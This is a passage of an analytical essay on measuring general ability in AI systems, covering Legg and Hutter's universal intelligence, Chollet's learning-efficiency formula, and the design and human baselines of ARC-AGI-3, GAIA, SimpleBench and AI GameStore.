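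There is good evidence that something like this happens. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), analysed a large public collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when he included size separately in the statistical model. Krakauer looked at release dates, since early models are bad at nearly everything and later ones good at nearly everything. The general factor still captured 77% after he removed the trend over time. This result rules out a steady upward trend as the whole explanation, but models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size.

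Krakauer also suggests that the factor weakened once companies began to build models specialised for reasoning, because its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64%. He rightly calls the result provisional. The lower figure comes from only four models, so at most three components can share the variance, and the largest would account for at least a third of it even if the scores were meaningless.

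The general factor can still be useful. Size may improve many abilities because bigger models learn better in general, and someone choosing between ordinary models can use their mathematics scores to guess how well each will program. That guess depends on developers continuing to build models in much the same way. A company could train a model on millions of grid puzzles and raise its puzzle score without improving its programming. A short test is a poor guide to a model's other abilities when its developers have prepared it for that test.

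### The same question in people and machines

Comparing scores also requires the test to measure the same thing in both groups, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. A test meets it if test-takers with equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever group they belong to. To check this, an analyst can model the expected score on each item as *a* + *b* × ability, where *a* reflects how easy the item is for that group and *b* how strongly success depends on the ability. If either number differs between the groups, test-takers with the same score may differ in ability.

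Most people can repeat a list of only about seven digits, so the length they manage is a fair measure of working memory. A language model can copy the list from its input, so its score depends much more on how it takes in text. Spelling items have the opposite problem, because they can make a model look less able than it is. GPT-4 got no marks for recognising letters but full marks for writing ability, which would be very strange in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens, the chunks of text, often several letters long, that a model receives instead of individual letters.

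Burnell and colleagues accept that machine reading of this kind has no direct human equivalent. They treat it as an easier version of reading, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They also want each faculty tested in several formats, such as multiple choice and open answers, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores. Using several formats should reduce this effect, but it cannot show that a set of items depends on the same ability in a machine as in a person. Showing that would require comparing how scores on the items correlate across many people with how they correlate across many models.

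Krakauer's data weakly suggest that abilities group differently in AI models than in people. With the general factor removed, harder mathematics grouped with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with programming, whereas Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory would put the two kinds of mathematics together. The data cover only nineteen models, which is too few to settle the question.

A human-favouring test is designed to violate invariance. The tilt is the amount by which *a* in the formula is higher for people than for the machine. The argument from parity still holds with this tilt, but it fails if an item depends on reasoning in people and on something else in the machine. Their scores are then not on a common scale, so it makes no sense to say that one has caught up with the other.

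### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid these difficulties by no longer trying to measure intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. Generality is the aim of building systems that do many tasks, stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and realism is the belief that an inner property called intelligence explains success. They would keep only generality, which they define as a model's expected score on a task drawn from *Q*, an imagined distribution that gives every task a probability.

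Part of their case is convincing. A firm that wants one program for a hundred office jobs can test it on a sample of those jobs without deciding what intelligence is. Correlated scores need not come from a single inner ability, as Thomson's explanation of *g* shows. Dhar and colleagues also found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not always rank higher on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. However, those votes reflect style as well as competence.

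Their proof that generality can hold without the other assumptions is weaker, because it relies on a story that assumes the result. In the story, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in stability prepares for only two of the sports and fails at polo. The one who believes in realism looks for an inner "athletic intelligence", and fails because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that no finite list of numbers could cover all three sports. But their definition of realism allows a list of any length, so three numbers, one for each sport, would be enough.

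The larger difficulty is choosing *Q*. Suppose that system A scores 90 on familiar clerical work and 30 on unfamiliar problems, while B scores 70 and 60. If *Q* is 80% clerical work, A leads by 78 to 68. If *Q* is split evenly between the two, B leads by 65 to 60. Whoever chooses *Q* therefore decides which system counts as more general, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they chose their weights. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but that helps only when people agree on what the sample should represent.

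They also fairly criticise their own definition for relying on an average, because one system might fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty, calculating how widely the successes are spread, and using the reciprocal of the spread as a measure of generality. The formula gives odd results. If one machine solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, the second has about 11 times the spread and so gets about one eleventh of the generality, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. A measure of how gradually success falls off would give both machines the same score for consistency, and evaluators could then report separately the difficulty each one reaches.

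To support testing on many tasks, Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem claiming that with *n* tasks and *m* questions on each, the error in estimating general performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). But an earlier line of their proof has two separate error terms, one that shrinks with *m* and one that shrinks with *n*, and they can't validly merge them. A million questions on each of four tasks would measure performance on those four precisely but leave performance on a fifth uncertain. Their argument still supports a simpler, useful conclusion, that evaluators who want to measure breadth should add tasks before they add questions.

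Expected performance is a good measure for someone who knows roughly what work a system will do. It is much less suited to general ability in the full sense, which includes unfamiliar tasks, because nobody can write down a distribution that covers them. If a developer prepares one system separately for each of a thousand listed tasks, and another system learns to do them without such help, both may get full marks, and their results will differ only on tasks outside the list.

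## Measuring general ability as learning efficiency

To find out whether a system can learn or whether its developers prepared it for each task, testers need tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Researchers who take this approach treat intelligence as the ability to learn or, in the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's phrase, "the capacity to acquire capacity". Two formulas are meant to measure this ability, one across every environment that a computer could simulate and the other across only tasks that matter to people.

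### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment is anything that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing better. This is a much broader category than ARC-AGI-3 games. In one of the paper's examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar each time it is right. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results may find a better guess.

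Their formula adds up an agent's performance in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
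- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

A ten-bit environment therefore has a weight of 1/1,024. If the shortest program for chess took 100 bits, which is surely too few, perfect play would add at most about 10^(−30) to the total. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward might gain only an extra hundredth of the reward in the ten-bit environment, but that would add about 10^(−5). Legg and Hutter therefore rank such a learner above Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

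Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, people expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits all four and gives 58 instead. Legg and Hutter want a measure that on average rewards agents for making the simple guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical reason to share that doubt is that most things people care about, such as holding a conversation, would take very long programs to simulate, so each adds next to nothing to the score.

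An agent's universal intelligence does not depend on how it acquired its ability. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments, because they care about what a machine can do rather than how it does it.

### Two problems with the formula

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest of its kind requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it in finite time. They admit that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

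A deeper problem is that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. A program's length depends on its language, so moving to another machine can change every *K* by up to a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. Because the weights are powers of two, a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million, even though 20 bits hardly changes the length of a program millions of bits long.

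Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. For any fixed behaviour that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the left key, there is an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent presses left but gives no further reward after any other move. A suitably chosen reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. An agent that always presses left then scores close to the highest possible total, while one that tries another key loses almost all the available reward. Similarly, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on the original machine can score close to the minimum on another.

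No sensible tester would pick such contrived machines, but ruling them out requires some principle for recognising a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter saw none. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

### The same test for people and a program

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test along these lines that a computer can run. They replaced the infinite sum with a finite sample of environments, and Kolmogorov complexity with a computable approximation. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop at any point and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. According to *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), the motive was that most existing tests had no mathematical foundation, could not handle every kind of subject, or both.

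The environments had to give an agent that moves at random an expected reward of zero, and no move could leave the agent stuck with good or bad rewards for ever. The second condition excludes the kind of trap that Leike and Hutter later used. Even so, the designers still decide which environments to include and how often each kind appears.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, and to a program called Q-learning. Each test had seven exercises, which used three to nine coloured squares and totalled 350 moves. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the squares in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards. The player had to work out which character was which, and then where to go. The characters appeared as neutral symbols because a skull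 and crossbones for Evil would have given people a hint.

Q-learning is a standard and very simple method. The program keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation, and adjusts the estimate after every move. The program averaged 0.259 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference well within what chance would produce. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex, and the link between complexity and score was stronger for the program.

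Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded from this that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that the program was as intelligent as the university staff. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, or even the best learning program of its day. The staff could also do many things that it could not, such as read the instructions, so the similar scores pointed to a fault in the test.

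This reasoning needs care, because anyone could use it to reject every test on which a machine catches up with people. It was sound in 2011 because overwhelming evidence from outside the test showed that the machine and the people differed. The outside evidence about current language models is much less one-sided, so a critic who dismissed a test only because such a model had matched people on it would be assuming the answer.

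The set-up also helped the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings on similar environments and kept a good one, which would mainly raise its score on tasks like these. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so people gained little from their skill at guessing what others intend. With only 20 people tested, a modest human lead could have gone unnoticed. Longer exercises might not have revealed one, though, because people already found some of the patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with many more moves.

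A species-neutral test can easily leave out most of what makes people generally capable, so testers who want those abilities to affect the score have to choose tasks that use them. The same group moved in this direction. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists a proposal for the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a "more realistic" source of environments in which other agents play a larger part. With this added realism, however, a score no longer ranks all possible minds on one scale. A human-favouring test gives up neutrality altogether, but it should at least be able to distinguish a lecturer from a table of expected rewards. Until a test can do that, matching people on it means very little.

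### Chollet's formula

Chollet considers a single scale for all intelligence the wrong goal anyway. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills, over a stated set of tasks. For systems that reach an adequate level of skill, his formula is:

*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

The average covers the tasks in the chosen scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching that level. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training with all its situations, responses and feedback, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to the required skill, so a system that learns the task half the time loses half the credit. A good teacher can raise a system's score by making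 the better curricula more likely.

The other three terms all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough, which we can call the solution.

*GD*, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a test point at −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the two training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the test point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra program length, so the simplest rule that worked in the past may not be enough. This departs from Legg and Hutter's reliance on simplicity.

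*P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already has when training begins. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system gets almost no penalty for knowing French when the task is a grid puzzle.

*E*, or experience, is the total relevant information that is still new to the system at each step of training, again as a share of the solution. If a fast learner has everything it needs after 10 steps of a 100-step course, the other 90 add nothing to its experience, but all 100 count against a slow learner that needs them.

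To see how the terms work together, suppose the solution to a game is 1,000 bits long and each round of practice offers 40 bits of relevant information. Systems A and B both start with 200 of the solution's bits. A takes in everything at first sight and reaches the required skill after 20 rounds. B misses or forgets much of what it sees and needs 55 rounds to reach the same skill. System C's developers built in 880 of the bits, so it needs only three rounds. For simplicity, ω × θ is 1 and all three systems always learn the game.

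| System | *P* | Rounds of practice | *E* | *GD* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 55 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.88 | 3 | 0.12 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |

An ordinary benchmark would score the three equally, since they end up playing equally well. On Chollet's formula, A's score is more than twice B's because A needed less practice. C comes last even though it practised least. Its priors and experience add up to 1, as A's do, so the denominator is the same for both. C scores lower because of *GD*, which cannot exceed the part of the solution that was missing at the start. Comparing only the rounds of practice would have put C first, and the same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, which uses the number of actions as a proxy for efficiency.

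### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation according to how far the new situations differ from the old. A system shows local generalisation when it can handle new cases of a familiar task. A program that has trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs, for instance, can sort photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything the system has met. In 2019 he gave humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as the only examples. (A program that works through every possible game of noughts and crosses does not generalise at all, because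 nothing in the game can be new to it.)

It also matters to whom a task is new. Engineers who have studied a set of test questions can write a program to answer them, even if the program has never been given those questions before. Chollet wants tests to measure what he calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle tasks that are new to both the program and its developers.

Chollet's example of skill without much generalisation is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players in a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win. Chollet suggests giving such a program characters it has never played and measuring how much practice it needs, since a strong human player can do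 well with a new character at the first attempt.

François Chollet says he designed the original ARC puzzles to measure broad rather than extreme generalisation. A perfect score would therefore not show whether a system could handle an entirely new kind of task.

### Measuring the terms

Chollet's formula has the same basic difficulty as Legg and Hutter's, because no general method can find the shortest solution to a task. The choice of reference machine affects Chollet's formula less, since it uses ratios of lengths rather than powers of two. Twenty extra bits lengthen a 1,000-bit solution by only 2%, though they would matter much more for a puzzle with a 50-bit rule.

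Nobody can estimate the terms for a large language model, even roughly. Its starting state may consist of hundreds of billions of numbers, and there is no known way to work out how much of the solution to a new puzzle they contain. Estimating its experience would require knowing what was in the training text, how much of it was relevant and how much the model had already learned at each step.

Chollet concedes much of this. He says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, that ARC comes with no measure of generalisation difficulty, and that his definition is a guide for building tests and not the only valid one. Instead of measuring the terms, he proposes holding them roughly equal by comparing systems with similar priors on the same few examples. He also hoped to estimate each puzzle's generalisation difficulty from how many people solve it. Holding the terms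 equal is reasonable for two programs with similar training, but much weaker for a person and a language model, whose starting knowledge differs in ways that nobody can list.

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, offer a simpler definition, in which an agent is more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. But they do not say how to quantify efficiency and diversity or weigh them against each other, so their definition is no easier to use for measurement.

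### The human scope

A critic may also object that a definition limited to human tasks measures how closely a system resembles people. A machine that learned four-dimensional geometry very quickly would get no credit for it if the testers gave such tasks a value of zero.

Chollet replies that human intelligence is specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person does well at many sports, including some that have nothing to do with how our ancestors lived, but would not survive on the surface of Venus. He grants that there may be systems with a wider scope than ours, but argues that for now we can meaningfully assess only human-relevant tasks.

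The No Free Lunch theorems give some mathematical support for choosing a scope. They show that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can beat the others only where its assumptions fit the problems. According to Pfister and Jud, further assumptions make a learner more efficient, but they narrow the range of problems it can handle and are more likely to be wrong about the world.

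Chollet's reply seems to me largely right, and the 2011 experiment strengthens it, because an attempt at neutrality there hid a difference that everyone knew existed. But his reply doesn't make the choice of tasks less subjective. The values ω raise the same problem as the weights in a breadth test.

### How to count pretraining

The hardest question about Chollet's definition is whether pretraining, a language model's long first stage of training on text, counts as experience. If it does, the model has had far more practice than any person, so equal skill at a new task makes it the less efficient learner. One can also see pretraining as the model's counterpart to evolution, which gives people a head start by shaping their brains. On that view, only what happens during the test should count as experience.

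In 2019 Chollet was suspicious of pretraining, which he listed among the ways developers could get good results on tests with many known tasks without making a system more flexible. He also had a reason to doubt the analogy between pretraining and evolution, which he describes as a very narrow channel for information. Genes can pass on only what affects survival and stays the same for a very long time, so people cannot inherit large amounts of specialised knowledge. The sizes involved support his point. The human genome has about three billion letters and would fit into less than a gigabyte, whereas the 405 billion numbers in the largest LLaMa 3.1 model take up about 800 gigabytes.

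Storage is a crude guide, however, because most of what a model stores is irrelevant to any given task. Evolution was also an inefficient process, since it took an enormous number of lives to produce the short human genome. And if a model's pretraining counts as experience, then in fairness a test volunteer's childhood should count too.

Pretraining counts against a model whether it is treated as a prior or as experience, because both appear in the formula's denominator. Suppose that pretraining gives a model 700 bits of a 1,000-bit solution, and that the model learns the other 300 during the test. If pretraining is a prior, *P* is 0.7 and *E* is 0.3, which add up to 1. If it is experience, *E* must include all the relevant information that the model was exposed to before it learned those 700 bits. If that is 4,700 bits, adding the 300 from the test brings *E* to 5. With a generalisation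 difficulty of 0.3 in both cases, the model scores 0.30 if pretraining is a prior and 0.06 if it is experience. The second score is lower because it also penalises wasteful learning before the test.

Pfister and Jud avoid the choice by counting all of an agent's information, including its skills, as knowledge, wherever it came from. Another way to avoid it is to set tasks that need only core knowledge. Chollet's formula then gives almost no weight to everything else the model learned in pretraining, because it is irrelevant to the task. This works well for a truly new puzzle, but poorly if the training text included hundreds of published puzzles of the same kind, along with people's explanations of how to solve them.

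How much prior learning to count probably depends on what one wants to know. An employer who wants to know how quickly a finished model will learn a new procedure can take its pretraining for granted, as she would an applicant's schooling. A scientist who wants to know whether the training method learns as efficiently as a human brain has to count all of the pretraining, and the human's childhood as well. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the first move of a game, so its scores help the employer somewhat and the scientist very little.

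## Choosing tasks that people can do and machines cannot look up

A language model may have read almost any published puzzle along with its solution, so test makers who want unfamiliar tasks often have to invent them. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio. Its developers wrote a description of each game, and colleagues reviewed it before anyone built a prototype. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, inventing a game was often harder than programming it. The studio tried out 414 games on members of the public, and the finished test has 135.

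### The design rules

The environments may draw only on core knowledge. A player can expect objects to persist, collide and pass behind one another, and may need to recognise a rotation, tell inside from outside, or allow for gravity. Some objects may pursue goals. The rules ban letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys. A key would prompt most people to look for a lock, and it would give the same hint to a model that has read descriptions of thousands of games.

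Each environment needs several mechanics, or rules about how things in the game behave, and the difficulty is supposed to come from combining them. In an invented example, level 1 might teach the player to push blocks, level 2 might show that blocks of the same colour merge, and level 4 might reverse gravity after every merger. The last level would require all three. The studio considers a game badly designed if it only makes the same maze bigger, presumably because a bigger maze requires more patience without teaching the player anything new.

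As a result, the levels do not provide independent evidence. A player who never discovers that blocks merge cannot get past level 2, however well they would have done on the later levels.

### The check for novelty

New environments must differ from existing video games and from one another. The studio used program length to compare two of its own environments. If a single program that solves both environments is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, one for each environment, the two are probably too alike.

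The idea is reasonable, because games with shared rules let a programmer reuse code, but the threshold is very lenient. Suppose A and B take 300 lines each, and 200 of those lines do the same job of pushing blocks around walls. A joint program needs those 200 lines once plus 100 for each game, or 400 in total. That is only a third shorter than two separate programs totalling 600 lines, so A and B count as different even though two thirds of each solution is identical.

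The games would fail only if the joint program shrank to 300 lines, the length of the solution to A alone. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than either, because it would then be a shorter solution to that game. Only games with nearly the same solution can then fail. A 100-line game whose rules all reappear in a 300-line game would pass, since the joint program needs at least 300 lines and the threshold is 200. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the check may catch a few more cases, but it mainly filters out near-duplicates.

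### The check for luck

ARC Prize admitted in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that random search could beat some of the preview games. The winner of its preview competition, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights) to predict which actions would change the picture. It used these predictions to guide its exploration and completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions.

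For the full test, the studio had computers play at random, and only accepted levels after the first if a million random moves failed to beat them. Another program mapped the states a level can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. With this map, a random player's chance of winning from a given state is the average of its chances from the states that each possible action leads to, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If a level has too many states to map, the program can still put limits on the chance.

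The studio's limit for random players was one win in 10,000 tries. They beat the first level of LS20 once in 355 tries, about 28 times as often as the limit allows. The level could stay because first levels are tutorials, and the studio accepts that random players will sometimes beat those.

However, a level that is hard to solve by purely random play may be much easier for a program that learns which actions to ignore. Suppose a level requires one exact sequence of ten presses on five keys. Random play finds it about once in 9.8 million tries, well within the limit. But if three of the keys do nothing at each step, a program that learns to ignore them has only two choices per move and succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. StochasticGoose learned to do something similar. The check for luck doesn't exclude such methods, so the foundation relies on its scoring, which gives little credit for a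 level that took far more actions than a person needs.

None of the checks in *ARC-AGI-3* removes an environment because a language model solved it. Selection therefore explains less of the very low scores of March 2026 than it does of the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that models had failed. It may still have contributed, because the foundation used early AI results from the preview to guide the design.

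### The check for human ease

Ten members of the public try each environment, and at least two of them must complete every level the first time they play it. If fewer do, the developer studies recordings to see where players got stuck and revises the environment.

How strict this is depends on the share *p* of people who could finish the environment. With *n* players, the chance of passing is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

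The formula starts from certainty and subtracts the chance that nobody finishes and the chance that exactly one person does.

| Share of people who can finish | Chance of passing with 10 players | Chance of passing with 7 players |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 30% | 85% | 67% |
| 20% | 62% | 42% |
| 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 5% | 9% | 4% |

The table has a column for seven players because the paper counts 2,893 attempts on 414 candidates, or about seven each. The paper excludes plays of 30 actions or fewer and sessions by people who made little effort, which may explain the difference.

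With ten players, an environment that only 20% of people can finish is more likely than not to pass the filter. One that only 10% can finish passes about a quarter of the time, and if the developer revised it without making it easier and tested it on a second group of ten, its overall chance of passing would rise to 46%. If 50% of people could finish each environment in one half of the candidates, and 10% could finish each in the other half, about a fifth of those that passed would be of the harder kind.

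Passing guarantees that somebody without special preparation can finish the environment the first time they see it. A machine's failure therefore can't be blamed on impossible levels or on rules too obscure for anyone to guess. Passing doesn't guarantee that a typical person would finish, although at least six people solved many of the environments.

It also does not follow that any one person could finish them all. Someone with an independent 90% chance on each of 55 environments would have a 0.3% chance of completing the set. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar point about the previous test, where "solvable" meant that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, had solved at least part of a task. The post's author knew of nobody who had solved every task in the set used for ranking AI systems. ARC Prize's phrase "100% solvable by humans"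 therefore describes what a panel of people can solve between them, and a human baseline needs separate evidence about how often individuals succeed.

### Errands with many steps

Test makers can also ask about the real world, as long as no single web page contains the answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 such questions for AI assistants. One starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver must identify the one who looks smaller, find his astronaut group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, ignoring those who never went. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes.

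Each step is simple, but one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. An assistant that gets 95% of steps right will complete ten in a row only 60% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will do so 90% of the time. People doing such errands tend to notice mistakes and go back, which the assistants of 2023 did much less reliably.

The researchers and paid annotators wrote the questions, and two further annotators answered each one independently. About 68% were fine as they stood, and the team corrected or dropped the rest. A finished question took about two hours of work. The human score of 92% comes from the annotators who were paid to check the questions, and it excludes questions on which disagreements remained unresolved. GPT-4 scored 15%, even though the researchers chose its add-on tools by hand for each question.

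In June 2026, a CustomGPT.ai system that combined four models scored 93.36% on the *GAIA Leaderboard*, just above the human figure. Entrants submit their own answers and the leaderboard marks only the final result, so a correct answer may come from faulty reasoning or from having seen the question before. Princeton's HAL team ran the public questions itself, using models released up to August 2025, and reports a best score of 64.85% in *GAIA Benchmark*. GPT-5, one of the four models in the June system, scored 62.8% there. The June system's additional 30 points may come from better software around the models, the different set of questions or preparation for the test, but the scores don't show which.

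GAIA tests how well a system carries out varied tasks with tools. This is close to what people want from an assistant, but it seldom requires discovering unknown rules. The questions are all in standard English and rely mostly on English web pages, which Mialon and colleagues call a big limitation.

### Trick questions

SimpleBench uses everyday language to lead models into mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the test in *SimpleBench* as having 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. They cover space and time, social situations and verbal tricks.

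Here is a made-up question in the same spirit. Sam puts six empty paper cups on the roof of his car, adds two more, and drives ten miles along a motorway. How many cups are on the roof when he arrives? Anyone who pictures the journey will say none. The wording resembles thousands of school sums, so a model that relies on the resemblance, in effect looking the question up, will produce the wrong answer, eight.

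The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, says that each answered 25 random questions, for a total of 225. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

Models have improved a lot on these questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an older copy of SimpleBench's website with 76.4%. The site's introduction still says that people beat every model, including the best, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. However, Tabbit lists September 2026 scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, though it warns that it could not recheck them. If these scores are right, the models are level with the nine volunteers, since a three-point lead is well within the margin of error.

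The standard instructions also include the line "you always pick the most realistic answer", which is a sizeable hint to the models because the test is full of sums that ignore reality. SimpleBench samples common sense about familiar situations, and only as far as a short text can test it.

### Games that people already play

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing machines on games that people designed for other people. Ideally, they would draw from every game that people could invent and others would enjoy. They would give more weight to the kinds that people are more likely to create and pass on, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights favour simplicity.

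They took the top 100 games in five categories from each of 15 countries' App Store charts and added 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which games a person could play within a few minutes without much specialised knowledge, and which could feasibly be rebuilt with a numerical score. This left 100 games.

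Another model wrote a simplified version of each game. The researchers played it and asked the model for corrections until the copy worked, which took about half an hour per game. Observers rated the mechanics of the copies 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. The team published a tenth of the games and kept the rest private.

The 106 human players each tried ten games for two minutes at a time. Seven models played the same games, with a pause after every second of play to give them time to compute their next moves. Unlike the players of ARC-AGI-3, they received a description of each game. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and models took at least twelve times as long as people.

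The 8.5% is a geometric mean, and Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games and scored between 10 and 30% of the human level in most of the others. A model that scored 20% on 65 games and the 1% minimum on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 7%, so the 8.5% combines near-total failures with modest successes.

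The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games as on games that need quick reactions, so slow reactions are probably not the main reason for their low scores. They had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. They came close to human scores mainly on games that relied heavily on one ability. All seven models date from 2025, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen so much since then that the 8.5% figure is probably out of date.

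Using popular games sacrifices some of the novelty that ARC Prize sought. A volunteer who has spent years matching coloured sweets on a phone will recognise a copy at once. A model may have read guides to the original, but reading about a game is very different from playing it. The human advantage in these games comes partly from practice, so the comparison is weaker evidence of who learns faster.

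| Test | Source of the tasks | Human result | Recent AI result | What it mainly samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games invented for the test | At least two of about ten players finished each one | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software | Discovering rules and goals |
| GAIA | Errands with web pages and files | 92% | 93.4%, submitted by the entrant | Completing many steps with tools |
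| SimpleBench | Trick questions | 83.7% | 86.6%, unconfirmed | Everyday common sense |
| AI GameStore | Copies of popular games | Median counted as 100% | 8.5%, models from 2025 | Picking up varied casual games |

### Whether coloured grids are free of culture

ARC Prize bans words and symbols from its tasks to keep out knowledge that people acquire from their culture. Psychologists once had similar hopes for intelligence tests made of abstract shapes, and some called them culture-free. But scores on these tests rose steeply over the twentieth century. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 IQ points on one of them between 1952 and 1982, much too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Vocabulary scores in other countries generally rose far less. Psychologists disagree about the reasons, but performance on abstract shapes clearly depends on the world in which people grow up.

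ARC-AGI-3 also draws on cultural knowledge, mostly from video games. Someone who has never played one might take a while to grasp conventions such as levels, lives and a limited supply of energy. The BP35 player who expected a Mario pipe was relying on experience of video games too. The foundation tested its environments on people who came to a centre in San Francisco, and in some villages fewer than two in ten people might finish them.

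This weakens the claim about core knowledge more than it weakens the argument from parity. If familiarity with games helps the volunteers, it tilts the test further in their favour. Models have also learned much about games from guides and program code, which offsets some of this advantage. But the human baseline then comes from adults who are used to screens.

### What the tasks leave out

No ARC-AGI-3 environment contains a conversation or requires a body. Objects in a game may chase the player, but the player never has to persuade, teach or console anyone. A critic can fairly ask why success in these games should count as evidence of general ability.

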